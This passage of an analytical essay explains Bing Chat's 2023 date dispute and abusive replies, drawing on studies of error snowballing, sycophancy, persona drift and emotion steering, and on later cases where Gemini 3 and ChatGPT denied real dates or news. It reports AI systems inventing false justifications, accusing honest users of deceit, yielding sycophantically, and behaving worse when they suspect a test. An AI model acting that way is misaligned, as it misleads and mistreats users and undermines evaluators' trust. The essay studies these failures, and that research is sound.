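Zhang and colleagues call this snowballing and attribute it to the model giving its answer before any reasoning. More than 95% of the replies began with "Yes" or "No", and once "No" was in the text, the most likely continuation was a reason for "No". When the researchers added "Let's think step by step" to the questions, GPT-4's error rate fell from 83.4% to 3.9%.

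The high error rates partly reflect the design. Every question in a set had the same right answer, so a model that tended to give the other answer would do very badly. A habit of saying "no" could explain the results on prime numbers, since the model would first deny that the number was prime and then deny that it had the factor it had given. But that habit can't explain the other two sets, where the model first said "yes" and then rejected its own reason.

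In its fourth reply, Bing Chat supported its claim about the film by saying that February 2023 came before December 2022. This looks like a snowballed error, because Bing Chat compared the years correctly one turn later. It later supported the false year in the same way, by claiming that the user's phone was broken and that it had "many reliable sources" of its own. The experiment is less useful for explaining the original mistake, because a model doesn't need several steps of reasoning to determine whether a well-known film is out.

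Snowballing also occurs in longer answers. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, checked successive claims in answers by open models of different sizes. In the smallest model, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim as after a supported one. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the ratio was 1.71, although the larger model made fewer unsupported claims overall. The ratio stayed above 1 when Chakrabarti looked only at answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims, so difficult subjects probably don't explain the whole effect.

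The models' uncertainty, meaning how widely they spread probability over possible next tokens, jumped at the first unsupported claim, then fell by half within one token. A model may therefore show little sign of doubt just after making something up, which fits the confident tone of Bing Chat's explanations.

### Showing or hiding the first answer

Zhang and colleagues studied errors within one reply. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, looked at what happens in the next turn, mainly using Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google. Their experiment had four steps:

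1. The model chose between two possible latitudes for a city. The researchers took the probability it gave to its choice as its confidence.
2. A second prompt either showed the model its first answer or replaced that answer with "xx".
3. The same prompt described advice from another model, which agreed with the first answer, opposed it or was blank. It also gave the adviser's accuracy, from 50% to 100%. The adviser did not exist.
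4. The model gave its final answer.

Hiding the answer works because the model has no memory of it apart from the text. A person would remember what they had said.

| How often the model changed its answer | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average over all kinds of advice | 32.5% | 13.1% |
| With opposing advice | 85.0% | 39.2% |

When the model was shown its earlier answer and the advice was blank, it never changed that answer. Showing the answer also raised the model's confidence by about 21 percentage points, though it added no new information about the city. GPT-4o and o1-preview, two OpenAI models, also changed their answers less often when those answers were shown.

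To test whether the model was simply copying its first answer, the researchers asked it which of two numbers was even, a question it always got right, and sometimes showed the wrong number as its first answer. It changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time but its real answer only 8.8% of the time, so it was still taking the question into account.

Whose answer the model saw also mattered. When the prompt attributed the first answer to a different model, Gemma changed it about as often when it was visible (33.2%) as when it was hidden (31.3%). This fits poorly with Parakhin's explanation that Bing Chat mixed up who had said what. If Bing Chat's model worked like Gemma, losing track of which statements were its own should have made it less likely to keep insisting that the year was 2022.

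Gemma also overreacted to criticism. If p is the model's confidence in its answer and r is the adviser's accuracy, its confidence after opposing advice should be:

(1 − r)p / [(1 − r)p + r(1 − p)]

For instance, a model that is 80% confident and hears the opposite from an adviser with 70% accuracy should become 63% confident and keep its answer. But with the first answer hidden, Gemma's confidence fell on average 2.58 times as far as it should under the formula. In this example, a drop that large would leave the model about 37% confident, and it would switch. Gemma gave agreeing advice roughly the right weight.

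Whether the model kept or changed its answer depended heavily on its initial confidence. When its initial answer was hidden and the adviser was right 70% of the time, it usually changed its answer if its confidence was below about 96% and usually kept it otherwise. A threshold like this might explain why Bing Chat apologized to Todd Bishop but not to Harry McCracken, since a small difference in confidence could lead to opposite responses. There is no record of its confidence in either case.

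The experiment was much simpler than a real argument because the model had only two options and the objection came from a supposed expert with a stated accuracy. Curious_Evolver, by contrast, was an anonymous user whom Bing Chat could invent reasons to distrust.

### Errors over many turns

Microsoft blamed very long chats for Bing Chat's behavior, but Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, found that two turns can be enough to cause trouble. They divided each of 600 tasks, such as writing code or solving arithmetic problems, into pieces of information, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. They tested 15 models in more than 200,000 conversations.

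When the models received a task in pieces over several messages, their scores were on average 39% lower than when they received it all at once. Putting all the pieces in one message restored nearly all of the loss, so the rewording explained little of it. The models' best attempts were only somewhat worse, but the gap between their best and worst attempts at the same task more than doubled.

Laban and Hayashi attribute part of the problem to models proposing full solutions before they had the necessary information, then relying too much on those solutions when the rest arrived. Repeating all the information at the end, with the earlier attempts still in the text, raised GPT-4o's score on four of the tasks from 59.1 to 76.6. It had scored 93.0 when it received everything at the start.

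Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that the models misread what the user wants rather than lose ability. That could explain Bing Chat's first reply, which was about the wrong *Avatar* film. It doesn't fit the dispute that followed, because the user's correction, "No today is 2023", is hard to misread.

A long conversation might also cause errors simply because the model has more text to process. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) separated this effect from the effect of earlier mistakes. The researchers gave models a list of words, each with a number, and had them keep a running total as new words came up. They edited the record of the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share was wrong, and measured accuracy at the hundredth turn.

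With a fully correct record, the largest models were still almost perfect after 100 turns. As the researchers planted more errors in the record, accuracy fell, even in models with more than 200 billion parameters. Larger models therefore largely overcame the problem of length, but not the effect of their own mistakes. This suggests that Bing Chat's earlier statements may have mattered more than the length of the chat.

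Models that wrote out private reasoning before each answer did not have this problem. Their reasoning started afresh at each step and didn't refer to the earlier answers. Judging by the longer copy of its prompt, Bing Chat wrote only a line or two before replying, mostly about whether to search. But the two reasoning models that Laban and Hayashi tested did as badly as the others, perhaps because their longer replies contained more assumptions.

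Work from 2026 supports the idea that earlier replies cause many of these errors:

- *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) examined failed conversations about tasks that the model could usually solve in one message. It traced 70% to 90% of the errors to the model's previous replies.
- *The Cost of Conversation* (2026) found that deleting earlier replies improved the accuracy of all six models it tested on questions about videos, by between 2.4 and 12.1 percentage points.
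- Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, tested models on difficult questions about law, medicine, research and coding. With web search, the best set-up, using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, still made unsupported claims about 30% of the time. Such errors became more common in later turns as earlier ones spread.

Training can reduce the problem. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, trained small open models to answer a task spread over several turns as if they had received it in one message. The models recovered 92% to 100% of their single-message performance.

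### Giving in to a user who is wrong

Many models give in to a user's view even when their first answer was correct, a fault called sycophancy. Making models yield more often is therefore not an adequate remedy for those that stick to wrong answers.

Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026), in *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, looked for both faults in the same models. They asked 2,511 solvable math questions and challenged every answer in three ways. One was "Are you sure?", another repeated the answer and asked if it was correct, and the last suggested a different number that was wrong. The ranges cover all three:

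| Model | Right answers kept | Wrong answers corrected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 99.2–99.5% | about 5–10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.0–98.3% | 11.8–23.5% |
| A 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model | 56.6–69.1% | 62–70% |

GPT-4o hardly ever abandoned a right answer, but it repeated its wrong ones more than 70% of the time. The DeepSeek model corrected most of its mistakes but changed 31% to 43% of its right answers to wrong ones. The figures for wrong answers are based on few cases, since GPT-4o got only about 75 of the questions wrong and Claude about 50. Those were probably the hardest questions for each model, so a second attempt might well fail too.

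Current models vary just as widely. In *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026), a simulated engineering student presents correct work and insists that it is wrong. Google's Gemini 4 Argon confirmed the work 98.5% of the time, compared with 92.5% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, 80.0% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 76.0% for GPT-5.6 Luna. These scores don't measure how readily the models accept a valid correction. A model that approved all work would score 100% on this part of the test.

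### Why curing one fault can worsen the other

Suppose a developer tries to reduce sycophancy by training a model only on conversations in which the user objects to a correct first answer. The model can do perfectly by never changing its answer. If the user is right in every conversation, it can do perfectly by always giving in. To learn when to change its answer, the model needs both kinds of conversation and some way to judge who is right.

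Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, found signs of this trade-off in current models. They asked factual questions and added a claim that contradicted the model's answer. The claim came either from the user or from a source that the prompt described as reliable, such as an expert or a textbook. The claim was correct in half the cases.

Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's claim less often than Claude Sonnet 5 did (21% of the time versus 78%), but it also adopted the reliable source's claim less often (27% versus 98%). When the researchers instructed models not to defer to the user, the models also became less likely to accept corrections from other sources.

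Giving in to users and accepting correct claims also depend on some of the same parameters. In two small open models, Shapira and colleagues found 1,000 parameters, out of billions, that supported sycophancy and set them to zero. The models gave in to users less often and kept most of their other abilities, but they also accepted fewer correct claims from reliable sources. Setting 1,000 randomly chosen parameters of similar size to zero did little harm to general performance.

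A fair test therefore has to count good and bad changes together. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, gives a simple formula for this. Let a be the share of questions the model gets right at first, k the share of those right answers that it drops after an objection, and c the share of its wrong answers that it corrects. The objection changes its accuracy by:

(1 − a)c − ak

Objections raise a model's accuracy when a, the share of answers it first gets right, is below c / (c + k), where c is the share of wrong answers it corrects and k is the share of right answers it drops. Lee tested this on small open models with the objection "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Qwen3-4B got 66% of its answers right at first. After the objection, it corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers and dropped 13.6% of its right ones, so its accuracy rose by 5.7 points. When Lee limited its replies to 96 tokens,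 which left it little room to work out whether the user was right, it corrected only 12.3% of its wrong answers and its accuracy fell slightly.

Lee also tried to remove the model's tendency to give in by changing its internal activity. In a version of the test that left the model no room to reason, this change reduced the share of right answers that it abandoned from 6.1% to zero. But the share of wrong answers it corrected also fell, from 13.8% to 1.5%, which a test that counted only abandoned right answers would have missed.

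Other tests separate sycophancy from stubbornness by varying what the user provides. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) adds unsupported pressure from the user, a text that contradicts the model's answer, or both. It counts a model as sycophantic if it follows the pressure and stubborn if it ignores the text. However, the texts are deliberately false, so a model counted as stubborn may be factually correct.

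Curious_Evolver's report of the date on their phone falls somewhere between pressure and evidence. Shapira and colleagues tested something similar by having the user report the result of a lookup tool. Most current models gave this report nearly as much weight as a result they received directly from the tool. These models would probably have taken the phone's date seriously.

### How far this explains Bing Chat's replies

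These experiments help explain why Bing Chat invented reasons for its false claims in the *Avatar* argument, as ChatGPT and GPT-4 did in the snowballing experiment, and why it became more insistent as its own replies accumulated. Both could have happened without the model believing that it was 2022. GPT-4 usually rejected its own false reasons when asked about them separately, so Bing Chat might have given the right year in a new chat even while denying it in the old one.

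In the fifth turn, Bing Chat told the user "You are right" and gave up the correct date, but kept its claim about the film. A tendency to stick to earlier answers doesn't explain why it gave up the date, which was also an earlier answer. OLMo-2 7B, one of the models in Lee's experiment, also conceded in words much more often than it changed its answer. It opened about 80% of its replies with a concession but dropped only about 20% of its right answers and corrected about a third of its wrong ones.

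The experiments are much less useful for explaining the hostility, because they measured whether a model changed its answer, not how it treated the person who objected. A model could insist on the wrong year indefinitely while remaining polite. As with the false year, the first insult probably made others more likely, but something else must have caused the first one.

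## Why the replies accused the user

The accusations need a separate explanation from the false claims, because Bing Chat sometimes made one without the other. In its seventh reply to Curious_Evolver, it was wrong but politely blamed the user's phone. When it was right about Gertrude von Splonk, it was still abusive.

Some of the accusations were guesses about why the user kept saying 2023, for instance that the user was confused or trying to deceive. Others were complaints about the user's conduct, such as "You have not been a good user".

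The accusations have three main explanations, and more than one may be true. The model may have inferred from its false claim about the year that the user had to be mistaken or dishonest. It may have imitated quarrels in its training text. Or the conversation may have shifted it from playing a helpful assistant to playing a more hostile character.

### Inference from a false certainty

If you were certain it was 2022 and a stranger kept telling you it was 2023, you would probably decide they were confused or joking. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much that conclusion depends on how certain you were to begin with.

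The numbers here are only an illustration. Suppose that the year is either 2022 or 2023 and that a user in 2023 always says so. A user in 2022 says "2023" one time in a hundred, by mistake, as a joke or as a lie. If p is the probability that the model first gives to 2022, then after the user says "2023" it should be:

0.01p / [0.01p + (1 − p)]

If p is 0.999, there is about a 91% chance that the user is mistaken, joking or lying. If p is 0.9, that chance falls to about 8%, so the user is probably right. The model treats the user's claim correctly in both cases, so if it wrongly suspects an honest user, the error comes from setting p at 0.999.

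The date on the user's phone should have helped, but it reached the model only as something the user typed. Suppose that nine in ten of the false claims are honest mistakes and the rest are jokes or lies. Someone who is honestly mistaken will usually see the right year on their phone, so suppose that only one in a hundred of them reports 2023. A joker or liar reports 2023 anyway. With p at 0.999, the probabilities become:

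| | After "it is 2023" | After "my phone says 2023" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The user is right | 9% | 48% |
| The user is honestly mistaken | 82% | 4% |
| The user is joking or lying | 9% | 48% |

The phone report nearly rules out an honest mistake. A model that still won't accept 2023 is left mostly with bad faith.

In Willison's transcription, Bing Chat suggested in its sixth reply that the user was "confused or mistaken" and in its seventh that the phone was faulty. In the ninth it wrote, "Maybe you are joking, or maybe you are serious", and in the twelfth it said that the user had tried to deceive it. The instruction about users who try to manipulate the chatbot may have made that accusation more likely.

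However, the phone report should also have made 2023 much more probable, and Bing Chat said in its next reply that it was "very confident" that it was 2022. To stay that confident, a model would need to start far above 0.999. If it starts at 0.99999, the chance that the user is right is only about 1% after the phone report. Bing Chat can't have begun the conversation that certain, because it gave the correct date in the third turn. Any such certainty must have developed later, perhaps as its own statements of the false year accumulated.

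Current models also have to decide how far to trust a user's word. Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, had simulated users challenge seven models, sometimes when the model was right and sometimes when it was wrong. The users gave no arguments. The researchers measured how well each model told the two situations apart:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is how often the model gives in when the user is right, and F is how often it gives in when the user is wrong. The function z converts each rate into a number of standard deviations. A model that gives in equally often in both situations scores zero.

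Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-6 scored between 1.5 and 1.8. Four of the other models scored below 0.9, and the last, Llama 3.3, gave in so often that the researchers could not estimate its score reliably. The GPT-6 models gave in less when the users' wording became more forceful. Each extra point of pressure, on a scale based on human ratings, roughly halved their odds of giving in.

You would expect that result if the models treated a forceful demand without reasons as a sign of manipulation. But Basta and colleagues recorded only whether a model gave in, not what it wrote about the user, so this is only indirect evidence of suspicion.

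Inference from a false certainty could explain why Bing Chat suspected deceit, and perhaps why Google's Gemini 3 later suspected a trick over the date. It doesn't explain the complaints about conduct, because being wrong about the year doesn't make someone rude. It also can't explain why Bing Chat blamed a tester for thinking it was 2022, because Bing Chat had the year right in that conversation.

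### Continuing a quarrel

Parakhin's remark that an argument will most likely continue suggests a simpler cause. A language model's training text contains many arguments, and the next line in an argument is often an accusation.

Online conversations can contain warning signs before anyone is rude. *Conversations Gone Awry* (2018) compared online conversations that ended in personal attacks with ones that stayed civil. The civil conversations more often began with greetings and thanks. When the future attacker wrote the first comment, both sides tended to be direct, for example by asking direct questions. Curious_Evolver's quoted messages include several direct questions and no thanks, though many people type that way to a search engine.

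In *Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?*, Tantucci and Culpeper (2026) tested how ChatGPT continues a real quarrel. They used five filmed disputes over parking spaces. At each turn, they gave ChatGPT everything said so far and asked for the most plausible next response. They then scored ChatGPT's lines and the real ones for impoliteness, based on insulting phrases, rude words, use of "you" and length.

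ChatGPT's lines were milder than the real ones, but they became ruder by about one point every 15 turns, and later ones included a threat to scratch someone's car. ChatGPT also used indirect insults, mostly sarcasm, in 27% of its turns, compared with 9% for the people. In one dispute, a woman politely asked the man who was filming to move, but ChatGPT's version of her told him to "get a grip".

The experiment shows that a model with extensive safety training can still write an escalating quarrel. But ChatGPT was writing lines for other people, and nobody was arguing with it. OpenAI told Euronews (2026) that the study used GPT-4o, which it has since withdrawn.

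ChatGPT usually matched the rudeness of the line it was answering. Bing Chat became much ruder than Curious_Evolver, but its input also included its own increasingly harsh replies. In the parking experiment, each new line followed from what the people had actually said, so ChatGPT never had to continue from its own insults.

The wording of the *Avatar* replies suggests that Bing Chat was following its own earlier text closely:

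- Seven of the eight replies from the sixth to the thirteenth begin "I'm sorry, but".
- All eight contain a smiling emoji, including those that call the user stubborn or rude.
- The last three all include "You have not been a good user" and "I have been a good Bing".
- The eleventh and thirteenth share several whole sentences, such as "You have been wrong, confused, and rude".

Repetition of this kind makes further repetition more likely. In *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023), researchers repeated the sentence "Answer is A" in a model's input, and the probability that the model would write "A" after "Answer is" rose from 0.03 to almost 1. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) found that the effect is usually stronger for sentences that were more probable to begin with. A stock phrase from a quarrel would therefore be more likely to recur than an unusual one.

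Some of the accusations may even come from sentence structure. Curious_Evolver wrote, "i have had a good intention towards you at all times". Bing Chat replied, "You have only shown me bad intention towards me at all times", which reverses the user's sentence and adds an extra "me". The charge of deceit comes next, in the list "deceive me, confuse me, and annoy me". Bing Chat then praises itself in a matching list for not trying to "lie to you, mislead you, or bore you". The eleventh reply had already used the same pattern of three faults for the user and three virtues for the chatbot. Once that pattern was in the text, continuing it required three more faults, whether or not anything in the conversation supported them.

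Bing Chat also wrote this way when it wasn't arguing with the user. In a conversation Willison reproduces, a Reddit user, yaosio, asked it to recall an earlier session, and it produced an empty box. When yaosio pointed this out, Bing Chat agreed at once and said that something was wrong with its memory. When yaosio asked how that felt, it wrote nine sentences in a row beginning "I feel sad because" and then ten beginning "I feel scared because".

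Repetition can amplify a mood once it appears in the text, but it doesn't determine which mood appears first. A correction led to reproaches in one conversation and to despair in the other.

### A change of character

Developers train a chatbot to answer as a particular character, usually a helpful and even-tempered assistant. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) summarizes the writer nostalgebraist's view that this assistant is an underspecified fictional character, which the model fills in with patterns from its training. On that view, Bing Chat may have begun as a helpful search assistant and shifted to a different character while arguing with the user.

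Researchers can now look for such changes inside a model. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Some directions in the space of these numbers correspond to traits, so researchers can measure how strongly a reply expresses a trait. They can also strengthen the trait by adding to the activations along its direction, which is called steering. *Persona Vectors* (2025) derived such directions from descriptions of traits, including sycophancy and a tendency to make things up, and used them to monitor and change a model's character.

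Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, used a similar method to compare the assistant with many other characters. They studied three open models with 27 to 70 billion parameters:

1. They told each model to play 275 roles, such as analyst, ghost and trickster, and collected 1,200 replies for each role.
2. They averaged the activations for each role, leaving out replies in which the model didn't play it.
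3. They did the same for replies in which the model answered as itself.
4. They subtracted the average of the roles from the model's normal average. The result is a direction that they call the Assistant Axis.

The normal assistant was near one end of the main dimension on which the roles differed. When the researchers repeated the analysis with traits instead of roles, "calm" and "methodical" were at the assistant's end, and "bitter" and "mercurial" were at the other.

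Other models then played users in conversations with the tested models, which ran up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each kind of subject. The tested models stayed close to the assistant character when they helped with coding or writing. They drifted away from it when the user was working through emotional problems or when the conversation was about the nature of AI. Messages that pressed the model to reflect on itself, such as one that accused it of "still hedging", were among the strongest causes of drift.

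The *Avatar* conversation was about neither subject. A question about showtimes is the kind of narrow, practical request that kept the models in character. But in the tenth turn Curious_Evolver asked Bing Chat why it sounded aggressive, which invited it to reflect on its own behavior. The quoted messages after that were about trust and good intentions, and the replies became much harsher. Drift therefore fits the later part of the argument quite well but the ninth reply less well, because Bing Chat had already complained about the user wasting its time before anyone mentioned its tone.

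A model's position on the axis depended mostly on the user's latest message, and much less on its position one turn earlier. In one conversation, the researchers gave a model the role of a criminal information broker, and a series of ordinary how-to questions gradually returned it to the assistant role. If Bing Chat worked the same way, Curious_Evolver might have made its replies polite again by switching to an ordinary request, such as asking for a recipe.

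Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied behaviour closer to hostility. They had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, and used its activations on the stories to calculate a direction for each emotion. They then steered the model along these directions while it answered users who made implausible claims. Steering towards anger or away from calm made its replies harsher.

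In one test the user said that their paintings predicted the future. Claude normally disagreed politely and suggested ways to check. When researchers steered it strongly away from calm, it still disagreed, but it swore, told the user that they were having a mental breakdown and ordered them in capital letters to see a psychiatrist. The steering changed how Claude treated the user without changing its view of the claim. This is the clearest experimental evidence that a model's accusations and its position on the facts can have different causes. The steered reply also resembles Bing Chat's reply to Marcus Hutchins, which called him delusional.

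Sofroniew and colleagues also compared Claude before and after the training that made it an assistant. That training reduced the activity of the directions for "spiteful" and "obstinate", among others, which gives some support to the suspicion that Bing Chat's model had too little of it. But Claude was also polite before this training in the examples they printed, so a lack of it doesn't by itself produce insults.

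Researchers found no sign that Claude carried a lasting mood from one sentence to the next. It seemed to infer the relevant emotion from the text each time, and it used the same representations for the user, the assistant and people in stories. This makes it harder to tell a change in a model's character from imitation. A model processing a quarrel may activate its representation of anger to predict the next angry line.

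Repeated rejection does not always produce anger. In *Gemma Needs Help* (2026), researchers pressured models over several turns and had the replies scored for frustration. The average score for Google's Gemma 3 27B rose from 1.5 in the first turn to 5.5 in the eighth. More than 70% of its eight-turn conversations reached a high level of frustration, compared with under 1% for models outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) also found that frustration built up with each rejection and fell almost to zero after one neutral message.

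Yet the frustrated models in these studies often blamed themselves. One apologized "deeply and sincerely" for its repeated failures, and Gemini Flash fell into spirals of self-criticism. Bing Chat responded to yaosio in much the same way. Whether a model blames itself or the user may depend on whether it accepts the correction. A model that rejects the correction has no failure of its own to be upset about, so only the user is left to blame. This is a guess that neither study tested.

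### Telling the explanations apart

None of these studies used Bing Chat's model. Measuring or steering activations requires access to a model's internals, which Microsoft and OpenAI have not given outsiders for the early GPT-4. The models in the experiments are also newer, and their developers trained them differently.

There is some reason to think the results carry over to Bing Chat. The main dimension Lu and colleagues found was very similar in models from three companies, with correlations above 0.92. It was also present in a version of Gemma without assistant training, so it probably comes from human writing, which Bing Chat's model also learned from.

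Bing Chat's normal character may not have been a calm assistant. Parakhin later said that his team had designed it to be a little on edge. In the complaint from India that Willison found, the chat mode was already writing in the same parallel style. It told the user, "I do not need or want your feedback", then added a matching sentence about not respecting the feedback. If that was its ordinary character, it didn't have to change as much to start accusing users.

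The explanations do make different predictions, which someone with the original model could test by replaying the *Avatar* conversation:

| Explanation | Change to the conversation | Prediction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inference | Add a reliable page showing that it is 2023 | The suspicion stops, because the user's claim no longer needs explaining |
| Imitation | Make Bing Chat's earlier replies polite, but keep the false year in them | The insults mostly stop, but Bing Chat still says it is 2022 |
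| Change of character | Leave the text alone, but keep the activations within the assistant's normal range | The insults stop even though the quarrel is still in the text |

Lu and colleagues have already used the last method on other models. At each step, their software measured the activations along the Assistant Axis and raised any value that fell below a set minimum to that minimum. This reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% on prompts designed to change the model's character, with no loss of ability on the tests they used. They did not try it on a dispute over facts.

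Without such a test, the best evidence about the first reproach is the ninth reply itself. Bing Chat says that the user is wrong and that it doesn't know why. It guesses that they may be joking, adds "I don't appreciate it", and then tells them that they are wasting its time. This order suggests that the model both inferred a motive and imitated how people talk. It had ruled out that the year was 2023, so it had few innocent explanations left for the user's persistence, and it continued with what people often say to someone who won't drop a joke.

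## Later assistants that denied the date or the news

Later assistants have had disputes similar to the *Avatar* argument. A few of these show things that the Bing Chat transcripts don't, because users could read the reasoning the model wrote before it replied, or could switch its search tool on and off.

### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

Google released its Gemini 3 model on 18 November 2025. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later ran AI at Tesla, got access a day early and told the model the date. According to a TechCrunch report that BusinessGhana republished, Gemini 3 insisted that it was still 2024 and accused him of "trying to trick it". Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide* gives the model's knowledge cutoff as January 2025.

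Karpathy showed the assistant news articles, images and Google search results. It said they were AI-generated fakes and described the "dead giveaways". He wrote in his post about the conversation that it had even pointed to tiny details in the thumbnails of image results.

He then realized he had forgotten to turn on the search tool. After he turned it on, the model looked up the headlines he had shown it and found they were real. "My internal clock was wrong", it wrote, and it apologized for "gaslighting" him when he had been telling the truth.

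The search immediately ended an argument much like the one about *Avatar*. But this is only one case, and Karpathy suspected that he had been using an early version of Gemini 3 with a "stale system prompt". If that prompt contained an old date, it would help explain why Gemini 3 gave the year as 2024, whereas Bing Chat had no old date in its instructions when it gave the year as 2022.

The model rejected Google search results when Karpathy supplied them, but accepted them when they came from the search tool. A user can fake a screenshot much more easily than the output of a tool. As with Bing Chat, false certainty about the year may have made an honest user seem to be lying.

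### Search results treated as fiction

Other users found that Gemini 3 could doubt the date even when it had the correct one. The model writes out its reasoning before it replies, and Google shows users a lightly summarized version.

Alice Blair, who writes a newsletter about AI, published some of this text in *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*. The system prompt gave the date as 18 November 2025, and Blair had asked Gemini 3 for help editing a factual article about recent events. In its reasoning, the model described the article as "a purely fictional scenario with 2025 as the date" and treated GPT-5, which OpenAI had already released, as part of the fiction. It then returned the edits without mentioning any of this.

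In February 2026, another user published reasoning from conversations in which the model had searched the web:

- Asked who led the US Department of War, it found pages dated 2026 and wrote that they suggested "alternate reality or satire". It still gave the right name, Pete Hegseth.
- Asked about the vice president hosting an episode of a talk show, it called the search results "almost certainly simulated" and suspected that it was being tested. It noted that the prompt gave the date as 12 February 2026, but took this as further evidence of a test.
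- Asked about the most surprising events of 2026 so far, it considered whether the system clock was wrong.

In these conversations, the search tool returned current pages and the model read them, including their dates, but it then treated them as fiction. Searching more often wouldn't be enough to fix this, although a developer who saw only the outdated claims in the *Avatar* argument might conclude that the chatbot should do so.

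The user said that Gemini 3 nearly always reached a reasonable answer in the end. It did so by treating the situation as hypothetical, so someone who read only the reply wouldn't have noticed a problem. But a model that treats a true report as fictional might instead correct it. Google's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* warns that when a prompt contradicts real-world facts, such as by stating that crabs have never existed, the model "may revert to its training data". A true report may look just as false to a model with a cutoff of January 2025 if the events happened a year later.

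Google advises developers using Gemini 3 Flash, a faster version of Gemini 3, to tell the model its knowledge cutoff and add the line "Remember it is 2025 this year." Bing Chat's February rules had no such reminder. But Blair's case and the February cases suggest that stating the date doesn't always stop the denials.

Blair suspected that Google had trained the model on so many tests that it expected to be in one. Blair found that Gemini 3 could reproduce a marker that the designers of one set of tests put in their files so that developers could exclude those files from training data, which suggested that the model had been trained on test material. A Google employee replied that the company looks for the contents of tests rather than the marker, so the marker may have come from other pages that quote it. Another user wondered whether Google had made the model suspicious by training it to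 resist web pages that contain hidden instructions. There is little evidence for either idea.

This kind of suspicion could affect more than a model's answers about the news. *Models may behave worse when eval aware* describes tests in which Gemini's reasoning identified the situation as artificial. Sometimes this made it more likely to misbehave, typically because it treated the situation as a puzzle or a simulation without consequences. Those situations were artificial, but a model that mistakes real events for a simulation could also mistake its own real actions for simulated ones.

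Users tend to post the strangest reasoning they see, so these examples don't show how common such reasoning is. The displayed reasoning is also a summary and may leave out some of what led to the reply. Still, it is better evidence than the Bing transcripts, because Bing Chat showed users no reasoning about whether its search results were real.

### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

Early on 3 January 2026, US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas and flew him out of the country. About eight hours after the raid began, the magazine WIRED asked the free versions of four assistants why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured him. WIRED's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees* reports the results:

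- Gemini, running on Gemini 3, confirmed the attack and cited 15 sources.
- Anthropic's Claude first wrote, "This hasn't happened as of my knowledge cutoff in January 2025." It then searched, listed 10 news sources and summarized the events correctly.
- ChatGPT wrote, "That didn't happen", and said that Maduro was still in power. It suggested that sensational headlines or misinformation on social media had caused a mix-up.
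- Perplexity, a company whose main product is an AI search engine, said that credible reporting did not support the question's premise. It also suggested misinformation as the source.

Claude's reply shows that an initial false statement doesn't have to lead to more. Claude began with the same denial as ChatGPT, but then searched instead of arguing that the user was wrong.

WIRED called the failures "expected behavior" and blamed the models' knowledge cutoffs, which it gave as September 2024 for the ChatGPT model. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of language models, made a similar argument, both to WIRED and in his newsletter. In *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, he wrote that these models lack a stable picture of the world that they can revise, and that companies add everything else on top, with mixed reliability.

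The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University disagreed, arguing in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) that if the cutoff were the real limit, the answers would always be out of date. But when it asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, the chatbot searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI was unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center concluded that the problem was how the system decided when to search.

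The retest has a weakness, because OpenAI may have changed something in the meantime. Marcus got a correct answer within a couple of hours of WIRED's report and assumed the company had fixed this particular problem by hand. Readers commenting on Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* also reported correct answers that afternoon. A repair, more news stories or chance could each explain the change.

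But WIRED's results support the Tow Center's argument better than the retest does. All four assistants answered the same question on the same morning, and none of the models WIRED named had training data from after August 2025. Gemini and Claude still answered correctly because they searched. The training cutoff explains why ChatGPT's answer was out of date, but not why it answered without checking.

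Some Slashdot readers defended the chatbots. One argued that their makers had not designed them to report breaking news. Another found the raid so unlikely that they couldn't blame a model for doubting it. An unlikely claim is a good reason for caution, but also for a search, which takes a few seconds. A third reader objected less to the chatbots' ignorance than to their claiming to know things they didn't.

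The Tow Center also disputed the phrase "expected behavior". It pointed out that companies advertise live search as the remedy for old training data, and said that failing to use it for a simple question about the news was "a product defect". WIRED had advised users to remember that chatbots might be out of date. The Tow Center replied that users can't see or control the signals that determine whether a chatbot searches. The failure can be both predictable and a defect, so the two sides disagree mainly about who should guard against it.

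Perplexity's explanation was more specific. A spokesperson told WIRED that the company's system had classified the question as "likely fraud" and passed it to a "lower-tier model". Perplexity didn't say whether that model had searched, but said it had taken steps to prevent similar errors.

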